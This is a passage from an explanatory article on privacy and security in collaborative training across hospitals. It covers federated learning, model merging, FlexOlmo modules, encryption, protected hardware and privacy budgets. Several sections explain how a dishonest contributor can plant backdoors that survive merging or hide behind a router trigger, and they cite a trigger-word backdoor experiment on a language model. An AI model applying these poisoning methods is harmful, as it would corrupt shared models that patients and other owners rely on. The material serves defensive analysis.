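The hospitals could prevent the direct test by agreeing on the public X-rays before training starts. A hospital that refused to give predictions for its own X-rays would confirm that it had them. The server could still look for traces of a record in predictions about other images, but in the experiments with distilled students, this indirect attack exposed only a few records.

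*Breaching FedMD* (2023) tests whether a server can go further and reconstruct private images. It trains a network on public data to turn predictions back into pictures, and reports that the recovered images were accurate. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2026) write in *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning* that earlier reconstruction work on such systems aimed at typical features of a class and needed public data related to the private data.

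Wan and colleagues show that the server can copy a client's model instead. It trains a substitute on the client's scores from recent rounds, giving later rounds more weight. After ten rounds, for example, rounds 8, 9 and 10 might count for 30%, 33% and 37%. The server doesn't need to know the design of the client's network. The attack worked even when the private data were photographs of house numbers and the public data were pictures of animals and vehicles.

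Choosing unrelated public data is therefore not a reliable defence, and it makes the exchange less useful. In one system that Shi, Ouyang and Wang tested, switching to public pictures of different classes lowered the clients' accuracy from 75.4% to 68.4%.

As a defence, Wan and colleagues have each client add random noise to the scores for one class. The client picks the class where the noise would most disrupt the training of a substitute. They report that this balances accuracy and protection better than earlier defences. But within a round, the client adds the same amount to that class's score for every public picture, so a server that knew about the defence might be able to estimate this amount and subtract it.

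### Training without a server

Hospitals that don't trust any server can send their model parameters directly to one another. BrainTorrent, a brain-scan system that Luqman and colleagues describe, uses this decentralised training.

The pattern of who sends parameters to whom determines whether a peer sees more than a server would. Suppose the hospitals form a ring in which A exchanges parameters only with B and E. For one parameter, A has the value 2.0, B has 1.0 and E has 4.5. Hospital A averages the three to get 2.5, then trains on its own patients, which changes the value to 2.6. In the next round, it sends 2.6 to B.

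To calculate the change that A's patients caused, 0.1, B needs the average, 2.5, which depends on E's 4.5, a value B never saw. B and E can calculate the change exactly if they share what they know. If every hospital sends its parameters to all the others, B, C, D and E can each calculate it alone. Each of them then sees as much as a central server would without secure aggregation, so four hospitals could spy on A instead of one server.

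With secure aggregation, a server would see less than B does in either case. Peers also have records of similar patients, which can help them attack what they see. The hospitals could mask their messages, but in the ring this would give A little protection, because even if B learned only the sum of the values from A and C, it would have just two hospitals to separate.

Poisoning is harder to limit in a ring too. Hospital A can take the median of its own value and its neighbours' values. If these are 2.0, 1.0 and 100, the median is 2.0, but if both neighbours send 100, the median is 100. A's two neighbours can therefore control its model if both are dishonest, even though the other three of the five hospitals are honest.

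### Merging finished models

The hospitals may prefer to train separately and combine their models only at the end. If all of them start from the same base model, the simplest way is to add up the changes each one made. For base weights W₀ and changes ΔW₁ to ΔW_T from T hospitals, the merged weights are

W = W₀ + α(ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ + … + ΔW_T),

where the person who merges the models chooses α. If a base weight is 2.0, the changes are +0.4, −0.2 and +0.1, and α is 0.5, the merged weight is 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.15.

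This simple sum often loses accuracy because changes that help with one task interfere with another. *Accurate and Efficient Low-Rank Model Merging in Core Space* (Panariello, Marczak and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that reduce the interference, for example by removing outliers or resolving cases where one model raises a weight and another lowers it. The paper's own method merges LoRA changes in a smaller set of coordinates that can represent all of them exactly. With five models and tables 16 wide, each layer's change fits in an 80-by-80 table instead of, say, a 4,096-by-4,096 one.

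These better methods need to examine each hospital's change separately, so secure aggregation works only with the simple sum. Even then, as in federated learning, it can't protect two contributors from each other. If α is known, hospital A can calculate the other hospital's change exactly:

ΔW₂ = (W − W₀)/α − ΔW₁.

It can then add this change to the base and attack the other hospital's original model directly.

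The same arithmetic explains how a backdoor can survive merging. Suppose a model compares a score for "healthy" with a score for "pneumonia", and a dishonest hospital adds a weight of 10 that raises the "healthy" score whenever a white square appears in the X-ray. The honest hospitals' X-rays don't contain the square, so their changes leave that weight at zero. With α = 0.2, merging reduces the dishonest hospital's weight to 2, which isn't enough to change a diagnosis where "pneumonia" leads by 3 points. But an attacker who expects the merging can send a weight of 50, which leaves 10 after merging.

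Removing outliers might catch a weight of 50, but an attacker could spread the backdoor over many smaller changes. Deep networks respond to weight changes in more complicated ways than this example, so it shows why a backdoor can survive but doesn't measure how often that happens. If the person merging the models has kept the separate changes, they can remove a suspicious one and recalculate the simple sum.

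Merging models can also carry over memorised records. If one hospital's model has memorised a discharge letter, averaging its weights with those of other models shrinks the changes that made the letter probable, which may be enough to stop the merged model from reproducing it. But if several hospitals trained on the same letter, the changes in their models may reinforce one another. Anyone who can download the separate models can also attack whichever one memorised the most.

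### Separate modules that users can remove: FlexOlmo

A combined model can also keep each owner's contribution in a separate part. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia et al., 2025) describes a language model built this way at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit. The model is a mixture of experts, a network in which a small component called a router chooses which of several modules process each token.

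Each owner starts with a copy of the same public model, which has 7 billion parameters. The owner adds a second module next to the public one and trains only this new module and its row in the router. Everything else stays fixed so that modules trained by owners who never communicate still work together. The owner shares the module and the row, but not the training text.

To choose modules for a token, the combined model multiplies the token's list of numbers by each module's row to get a score. It uses the highest-scoring modules, usually four, and gives more weight to the outputs of those with higher scores. With only two modules, scores of 2 and 1 would give weights of 73% and 27%.

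The researchers simulated seven private datasets, including news, computer code and Reddit posts. On 31 tasks, the public model averaged 42.4 and the combined model averaged 52.4. In a smaller test with four modules, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. An ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data together scored 51.5, but used about twice the computation.

To find out whether someone could extract an owner's data, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics dataset. They gave a model the first 32 tokens of each document and had it write ten continuations of 256 tokens. A document counted as extracted if at least one continuation was 90% similar to the original:

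| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, not trained on the mathematics data | 0.1% |
| Model trained on the mathematics data alone | 1.6% |
| Combined model with the mathematics module | 0.7% |
| Control trained for 100 passes on a small dataset | 60% |

The control shows that the attack can find memorised text. The public model's 0.1% probably comes from predictable passages, since it had never trained on these documents.

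Ai2's own summary gives 0.7% as the rate for a module, but the paper gives it as the rate for the combined model. The 1.6% rate, about 160 of the 10,000 documents, is more relevant to an owner because anyone who has the weights can make the router send every token to the mathematics module and so keep the other modules from diluting what it memorised.

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues regard these rates as an upper limit for their datasets, because the mathematics data was the smallest set and the only one used three times. Rates for hospital letters could be higher, since the letters may contain more duplicates. The researchers recommend differentially private training for owners with sensitive data, and each owner can decide independently whether to use it.

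The router can also leak information. Each module's row in the router starts as the average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents, so it may reveal their general topics. Owners can also help tune the router by choosing public texts that resemble their private ones, and anyone who sees those texts learns what kind of data the owner has.

Outsiders may be able to learn about the router without the weights. *Characterizing Recoverable Expert-Utilization Signatures in Fine-Tuned Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports that attackers can use ordinary queries to learn which experts a model relies on, and that these patterns of expert use act as fingerprints of the training data. An attacker can then focus on the experts that specialise in the data he wants to extract, or plant a backdoor in an expert that the model rarely uses. In FlexOlmo, an owner supplies both a module and its row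 in the router. A dishonest owner could try to design the row so that the module activates mainly when a trigger appears, which would make the backdoor hard to find with ordinary tests.

### What removing a module undoes

The operator can remove a hospital's data from FlexOlmo by deleting the hospital's module and its row in the router. The other modules never trained on that data, so they don't need retraining. When the researchers removed the news module, the model became worse at writing news but changed little on other tasks. Deleting a module also removes any backdoor in it.

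Removing a hospital's module doesn't affect copies of the model that people have already downloaded, or student models trained on the old version's answers. Someone who has both versions can compare them to see what the module contributed. If another hospital holds a copy of the same patient letter, that hospital's module may still reproduce it.

Tuning the router, an optional step, adjusts all its rows together, so after a module is deleted, the other rows may still reflect that module and the public texts its owner chose. An operator who wants complete removal should go back to the untuned rows or retune the rows that remain.

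If a patient asks for her letters to be deleted, her hospital has to retrain its module without them or remove the whole module. The other four hospitals don't have to do anything, whereas a joint model would need retraining on all five hospitals' data.

Smaller modules may reduce memorisation. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) describes FlexMoRE, an independent Danish project that replaces most of FlexOlmo's full-size modules with LoRA tables. Its best version outperformed a model with full-size modules while using less than a third of the parameters. In Bossy and colleagues' experiments, narrower LoRA tables memorised much less. But the Danish team found that reasoning tasks need wider tables, so owners may have to choose between reasoning ability and privacy.

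### Predicting together without sharing models

Hospitals that don't want to share their models can still combine the models' predictions. In PRICURE, a system by Jarin and Eshete (2021), two servers calculate predictions without seeing the models or the patient's X-ray.

Each hospital splits every parameter into two random-looking pieces and sends one to each server. For example, it could split a weight of 7 into 62 and 45, which add up to 107, or 7 if only the last two digits are kept. Neither piece alone reveals the 7. The clinic that wants a diagnosis splits its X-ray in the same way. To add hidden numbers, each server adds its own pieces. Multiplying them requires extra messages between the servers, because the product depends on combinations of pieces that neither server has alone.

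The servers send their partial results to an aggregator, which combines them to get each hospital's prediction. The aggregator counts these predictions as votes, adds random noise and sends the clinic an encrypted answer. The hospitals have to trust the two servers not to share their pieces with each other, because together the pieces reveal every model and every X-ray. They also have to trust the aggregator, which sees each model's prediction before adding the noise and could use it for membership inference.

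The noise protects patients against the clinic. On hospital records, Jarin and Eshete found that a membership attack was right 61.2% of the time without noise and 52.1% with noise at ε = 0.1, compared with 50% for guessing. These are averages for one older attack, so some patients may be much more exposed.

The privacy loss also adds up with every answer. PATE stops using its private models once it has trained a student model, but PRICURE has to use the hospitals' models for every new patient.

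PRICURE may have added less noise than its stated ε requires. With 50 models, its reported accuracy in classifying handwritten digits was 92.6% at ε = 0.05, the same as without noise. If each model has one vote, the usual noise at this ε changes each digit's vote count by an average of 20. Even a unanimous vote should then give the wrong answer more than a third of the time.

The problem is worse for five hospitals. At ε = 0.1, the usual noise changes each count by ten votes on average, but there are only five votes. Even if all five models agreed on "pneumonia", the noise would change the answer to "healthy" about 38% of the time.

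The calculations are also slow. With 50 models, PRICURE took almost 13 minutes to classify one digit on an ordinary two-processor virtual machine, compared with 0.025 seconds without the protection. Using models from five hospitals instead of 50 models, and faster hardware, would reduce the delay, but a model that reads full-size X-rays would need many more calculations than the small networks in this test.

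## Which defences suit which setting?

PRICURE combines secure computation with random noise because the two protect against different people. Secure computation, like encryption and protected hardware, hides data from whoever runs the computers. The noise provides differential privacy, which limits what anyone can learn from the result.

Cryptography and noise protect against different risks, so neither can replace the other. Even if the ten employees in the earlier salary example had calculated both averages with perfect cryptography, anyone comparing the averages could still have worked out what the woman who left earned. Noise would have hidden her salary from people who read the averages. But if the employees had sent their salaries to a server that added the noise, the server's operator would have seen them all.

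An owner has to ask who runs the computers and who sees the result. A hospital that trains its pneumonia model on its own machines doesn't need to hide the X-rays from a cloud company, but it still needs differential privacy if outsiders can query the model.

### Calculating with encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it can't read. Suppose a clinic's secret key is 1,009, and the clinic encrypts a number by adding a random multiple of the key. It could encrypt 3 as 3 + 7 × 1,009 = 7,066 and 4 as 4 + 2 × 1,009 = 2,022. A server that doesn't know the key can add these to get 9,088 or multiply them to get 14,287,452. The clinic divides each result by 1,009 and keeps the remainders, 7 and 12, which are the sum and product of 3 and 4.

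This simple version is easy to break, so real schemes also add small random errors, which grow as the server calculates. The server has to refresh the encrypted numbers before the errors become too large, which is called bootstrapping and is slow. The server also has to approximate functions such as exponentials, because it can only add and multiply.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, ran a language model with 8 billion parameters on encrypted input. Processing 128 tokens took 366 seconds on one H100, a data-centre chip. The baseline method of arranging the data took 1,652 seconds.

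The client can keep its input secret without trusting the server, but it has to trust the server to calculate correctly. This arrangement would suit a clinic that queries another hospital's model. It wouldn't protect a hospital's own model on a rented computer, because the server can read the model's parameters.

Generating text takes much longer, because the model has to process each new token before it can choose the next. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) generated text entirely under encryption with the smallest GPT-2 model. Processing the prompt took 4,630 seconds and generating each token took 544, so a 100-token answer would take about 16 hours. *TurboFHE* (2026) describes software that divides such work among several chips, but homomorphic encryption is still far too slow for an ordinary chatbot.

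### Splitting a calculation between servers

In secure multi-party computation, several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their inputs. Secure aggregation is a simple case in which they need only a sum. PRICURE's two servers also have to multiply, which takes more communication.

Suppose the servers hold random-looking pieces of x = 7 and y = 3. They also hold pieces of two secret random numbers, a = 5 and b = 10, and of their product, 50. The servers combine their pieces to reveal only x − a = 2 and y − b = −7. These differences don't give away x or y, because a and b are still secret. The product is

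xy = ab + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b) = 50 + 20 − 35 − 14 = 21.

Each server can calculate its own piece of this total, so neither learns the 21. But every multiplication uses fresh random numbers and requires the servers to exchange values, and a neural network needs an enormous number of multiplications. The servers can put many values in one message, but they still have to send a lot of data over many rounds.

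Some systems reduce communication by using homomorphic encryption for part of the calculation. *EncFormer* (2026) reports sending 1.4 to 30.4 times less data during the multi-party steps than earlier systems of this kind.

The owners also have to trust the servers not to pool their pieces of the data. *Distributed HDMM* (Sedimo, Lashua and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company often can't find a second organisation that verifiably won't collude with it. Five hospitals could each run a server and split their data five ways, so that all five would have to collude to read it. But more servers would have to exchange more messages.

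### Protected hardware

Trusted execution environments are much faster because the processor computes on unencrypted data inside an isolated region. The hardware encrypts that region's memory with keys that the cloud company's software never receives. The processor also signs a report identifying the software it has loaded. The hospital checks this report, a step called remote attestation, before it sends the key that decrypts its X-rays.

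*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that confidential computing slowed well-configured language models by about 1% to 3% on NVIDIA's B200 chips. Training on eight chips slowed by 10% to 13%, because the chips must encrypt the data they send one another. Poorly configured software lost 30% to 40% of its speed. Asad and Grunseid both work at Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that requests took about 21% to 30% longer on the older H100.

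The hospital must trust the company that made the processor, and researchers broke several of these protections in 2026. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an attack on Intel and AMD hardware. The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access to insert a small circuit board, which costs less than $200 to build. The board silently blocks some writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. On Intel's hardware, the researchers used this to take full control of a protected virtual machine.

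Attacks of this kind are harder in a guarded data centre, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes, but guards don't protect the hospital from the company that runs the data centre. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports two attacks that a dishonest operator could carry out on AMD processors. One of them, Mior, read and changed protected memory in all 1,000 attempts. It also made a malicious machine's attestation report describe harmless software, so a hospital that checked the report would have seen nothing wrong. AMD has fixes for both attacks, but it planned to give server makers the full firmware only in November and December 2026. The hospital would have to make sure its cloud company had installed the fixes.

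Attestation can fail even when the attestation report is genuine. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), an attacker can let a client check a legitimate server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this.

### Combining the protections

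Suppose the five hospitals want to train a model designed by a software company, and the company wants to keep its design secret. Ordinary federated learning would give every hospital a copy of the model. Chen, Dethise and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning*, built a system called CITADEL++ for this situation. It works like this:

1. The hospitals encrypt their X-rays, the company encrypts its model and code, and they all upload the files to a cloud service.
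2. They check the attestation report of a protected key service and give it their keys.
3. The company's code calculates gradients on a separate protected machine for each hospital.
4. A protected coordinator sends each machine a random mask to add to its clipped gradients.
5. Another protected machine adds up the masked gradients and updates the model.
6. The coordinator stops training when the agreed privacy budget, the total privacy loss the hospitals will accept, runs out.

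The masks here add up to the noise that differential privacy requires, whereas in secure aggregation they cancel out. Suppose three hospitals' gradients are 3, 5 and 7, and their masks are +10, −14 and +5. Their machines send 13, −9 and 12, which add up to 16, the true total of 15 plus noise of 1.

This protects a hospital even if all the others collude with the company. If the first two hospitals reveal their gradients of 3 and 5, the company can subtract them from 16, but it gets 8 instead of the third hospital's 7. With ordinary secure aggregation, it would get 7.

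CITADEL++ can also add more noise in each training round than the final model needs, because it cancels part of that noise in the next round. In one test it cancelled 70%, leaving 30%, so the noise in each round can be about 3.3 times as large with about the same effect on the final model. The extra noise makes individual rounds harder to attack.

The hospitals can't inspect the company's secret code for attempts to smuggle out their data. CITADEL++ therefore runs the code with no access to the internet or shared storage, and starts a clean copy every round so the code can't save information from one round to the next. The key service discards the keys after training starts, so the company can't train again on the same X-rays without asking the hospitals.

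Chen and colleagues report that CITADEL++ was 7 to 543 times as fast as a cryptographic system on ordinary processors. Isolating the company's code added 3.6% to the training time for a 12-layer language model, but 44.3% for a small network that recognises digits.

The design relies on the AMD and Intel hardware protections that researchers broke in 2026. If an attacker could read a hospital's protected machine, the noise wouldn't stop them from seeing its X-rays directly. The noise would still protect patients from ordinary users of the finished model.

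### Keeping a privacy budget

A privacy budget has to cover every model that uses a patient's data. Suppose the hospital trains five models, each with a pure guarantee of ε = 1 for a single X-ray. The table applies the accuracy limit that Kulynych and colleagues cite to an attacker who starts at 50% and tries to guess whether the patient's data was used:

| Where the patient's data went | Total ε | Highest possible accuracy |
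|---|---|---|
| One X-ray in one model | 1 | 73% |
| One X-ray in all five models | 5 | 99.3% |
| One X-ray in one of five models trained on separate patients | 1 | 73% |
| Twenty X-rays in one model | 20 | Over 99.9999% |

Training on separate patients leaves each model with only a fifth of the data.

If the hospital needs all the data for every model, better accounting can lower the total. Sedimo and colleagues use a measure called ρ (rho), which suits noise drawn from a normal distribution. The values of ρ add up across releases, and the total converts to

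ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

With δ at one in a million, a ρ of about 0.0175 gives ε = 1. Five such models have a total ρ of about 0.087, which gives ε ≈ 2.3 instead of 5. The limit on an attacker's accuracy falls from 99.3% to about 91%. The hospital gets this lower limit without adding noise, because it no longer assumes the worst case for every model at once.

This accounting doesn't solve the problem of a patient with many records, because her guarantee still weakens with every extra X-ray. The δ grows too, and under the general rule for groups, a δ of one in a million for each X-ray gives no guarantee for the 20 together.

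The hospital could train with ε = 0.05 for each X-ray, so that the total for a patient with 20 X-rays is ε = 1. It could instead use at most two X-rays per patient with ε = 0.5 for each, which needs less noise but discards data. Or it could clip each patient's combined contribution, so that the guarantee applies directly to the patient, however many X-rays she has.

A privacy budget is harder to keep across several owners. If two hospitals treat the same patient and each releases a model that protects her at ε = 1, her total is 2, and neither hospital may know. They could check by matching their patient lists, but that would reveal who attends both. In a group of five hospitals, each could instead train at ε = 0.2. That would keep the total at 1 even for a patient who attends all five, but it would add a lot of noise that the many patients who attend only one don't need.

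### Adding noise once or 10,000 times

The amount of noise also depends on who adds it. Suppose 10,000 phone users want to count how many of them have a disease, and the true answer is 3,000. They could send their answers to a trusted party, which adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the total. By the formula above, this protects each person at ε ≈ 0.5, and the count is typically wrong by about 10.

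If they trust nobody, each person can add the same amount of noise to their own answer before sending it. This is called local differential privacy. Much of the noise cancels out, but not all of it. The variances add up, so the standard deviation of the total is

√10,000 × 10 = 1,000.

The error is 100 times larger than with a trusted party, and the count could easily come out as 2,000 or 4,000.

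The users can avoid most of this error if each adds noise with a standard deviation of only 0.1 and secure aggregation shows the server only the total. The combined noise then has a standard deviation of √10,000 × 0.1 = 10, the same as a trusted party would add. But noise of 0.1 hardly hides a yes or no, so this works only if the server can't see individual answers.

Dishonest users can weaken the protection by telling the server what noise they added. If half of all users do this, only √5,000 × 0.1 ≈ 7 of the noise still protects the others. To prepare for this, each user can add noise of 0.14, so that the honest half alone provides 10. The total noise is then about 14 when everyone is honest, still far below 1,000.

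Sedimo and colleagues use this approach to answer large sets of counting questions, and assume that most participants are honest. In simulations based on US census data, their system handled thousands of participants in under a minute and was about as accurate as a trusted party would be. Training a neural network would take much more work, because each training step needs a new noisy total.

Sharing the noise helps less when there are only five hospitals. Each holds its own patients' data, so it can add enough noise to protect them before sending anything. If all five do this, the error is √5 ≈ 2.2 times as large as if a single trusted party added the noise. A hospital that fears the other four might collude can't rely on their noise and has to add the full amount itself. To avoid the extra error, it would have to trust some of the others or use protected hardware, as CITADEL++ does.

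### When one defence gets in the way of another

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that robust aggregation needs to inspect. If four hospitals send updates close to 1 and the fifth sends 100, the server can recover only the total, about 104, and can't identify which hospital sent the extreme value.

One remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a hospital prove a fact about its update without revealing the update. Sedimo and colleagues cite two systems, ACORN and EIFFeL, that can prove an update is within a reasonable range. If the limit is 2, a hospital can't send 100, but it can still send a harmful update of 0.9 because the proof doesn't show that the update came from honest training. In tests by Dao and colleagues, size limits did little to stop repeated backdoor attacks.

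The server could also add up the hospitals' updates in small groups and compare the groups. But with only five hospitals, a group of two would hide each update by combining it with only one other. Protected hardware could instead run robust aggregation on the separate updates without showing them to the operator. CITADEL++ doesn't do this, because its masks hide each hospital's gradients from the code that combines them. Chen and colleagues suggest checking the datasets inside protected hardware before training, though a carefully poisoned X-ray might pass.

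Encrypted queries cause a similar problem. A hospital that can't read a clinic's queries can't check them for signs that the clinic is copying the model. It can still limit the number of queries, but an attacker can spread them over many accounts.

Differential privacy sometimes helps against poisoning, although its purpose is different. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on 67,349 extracts from film reviews. They planted a backdoor by inserting the meaningless word "cf" into some of them. They then compared private training with ONION, a defence that deletes words a language model finds out of place. The table shows how often the backdoor worked:

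| Poisoned records | No defence | Private training, ε = 1 | ONION |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 50.2% | 8.1% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 98.6% | 8.3% |

Private training limits the effect of each record, but thousands of poisoned records can push the model in the same direction. The formal guarantee is already meaningless at 67 records, since ε = 1 for one record becomes ε = 67 for 67 records, so the protection at that level must come from how clipping and noise work in practice. Private training also lowered accuracy on clean text from 95.9% to 90.1%. ONION lowered it by only about two percentage points, but would probably do worse against a trigger that reads naturally.

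Waheed and colleagues also cite experiments in which private models were easier to poison than ordinary ones. An owner who tested private training without varying the number of poisoned records could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

Some defences make other attacks easier. Adversarial training trains a model to give the right answer even when someone has slightly altered the input to fool it. Duddu and colleagues report that it makes membership inference easier, and suggest that overfitting and memorisation explain many such side effects. If a defence makes a model fit its training records more closely, attacks that rely on traces of those records are likely to work better.

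A defence's side effects are hard to predict in detail. Waheed and colleagues tested adversarial training against attribute inference and model extraction, and found no consistent effect on attribute inference. On CIFAR-10, stronger adversarial training made a stolen copy agree with the original about 8 percentage points more often, but it also made the original less accurate. The hospital should therefore repeat its privacy tests after adding any defence, even one unrelated to privacy.

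### Choosing a first defence

A hospital that lets outsiders query its model needs differential privacy as much as a federation does, although Luqman and colleagues don't list it for a single owner. The table below assumes the data describes people and that outsiders can query or download the models. An owner who trains on rented computers also needs protected hardware in any of the four settings.

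| Setting | Main exposure | First defence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner, one model | Users can identify or extract training records | Remove duplicates, then train with differential privacy for each patient | Copying of the model, and inference of facts about the whole dataset |
| One owner, several models | Attackers can combine answers from different models or versions | Set one privacy budget for all releases, or train each model on separate patients | Lower accuracy, and duplicates the owner doesn't recognise |
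| Several owners, one model | The server can read updates, and contributors can attack one another through the joint model | Use secure aggregation, with enough noise from each owner to allow for collusion | Poisoned updates that the server can't inspect, and inference of an owner's case mix |
| Several owners, several models | Other owners or the public can attack each shared model, module or set of predictions separately | Have each owner apply differential privacy before sharing anything | Backdoors, and privacy losses that add up for patients known to several owners |
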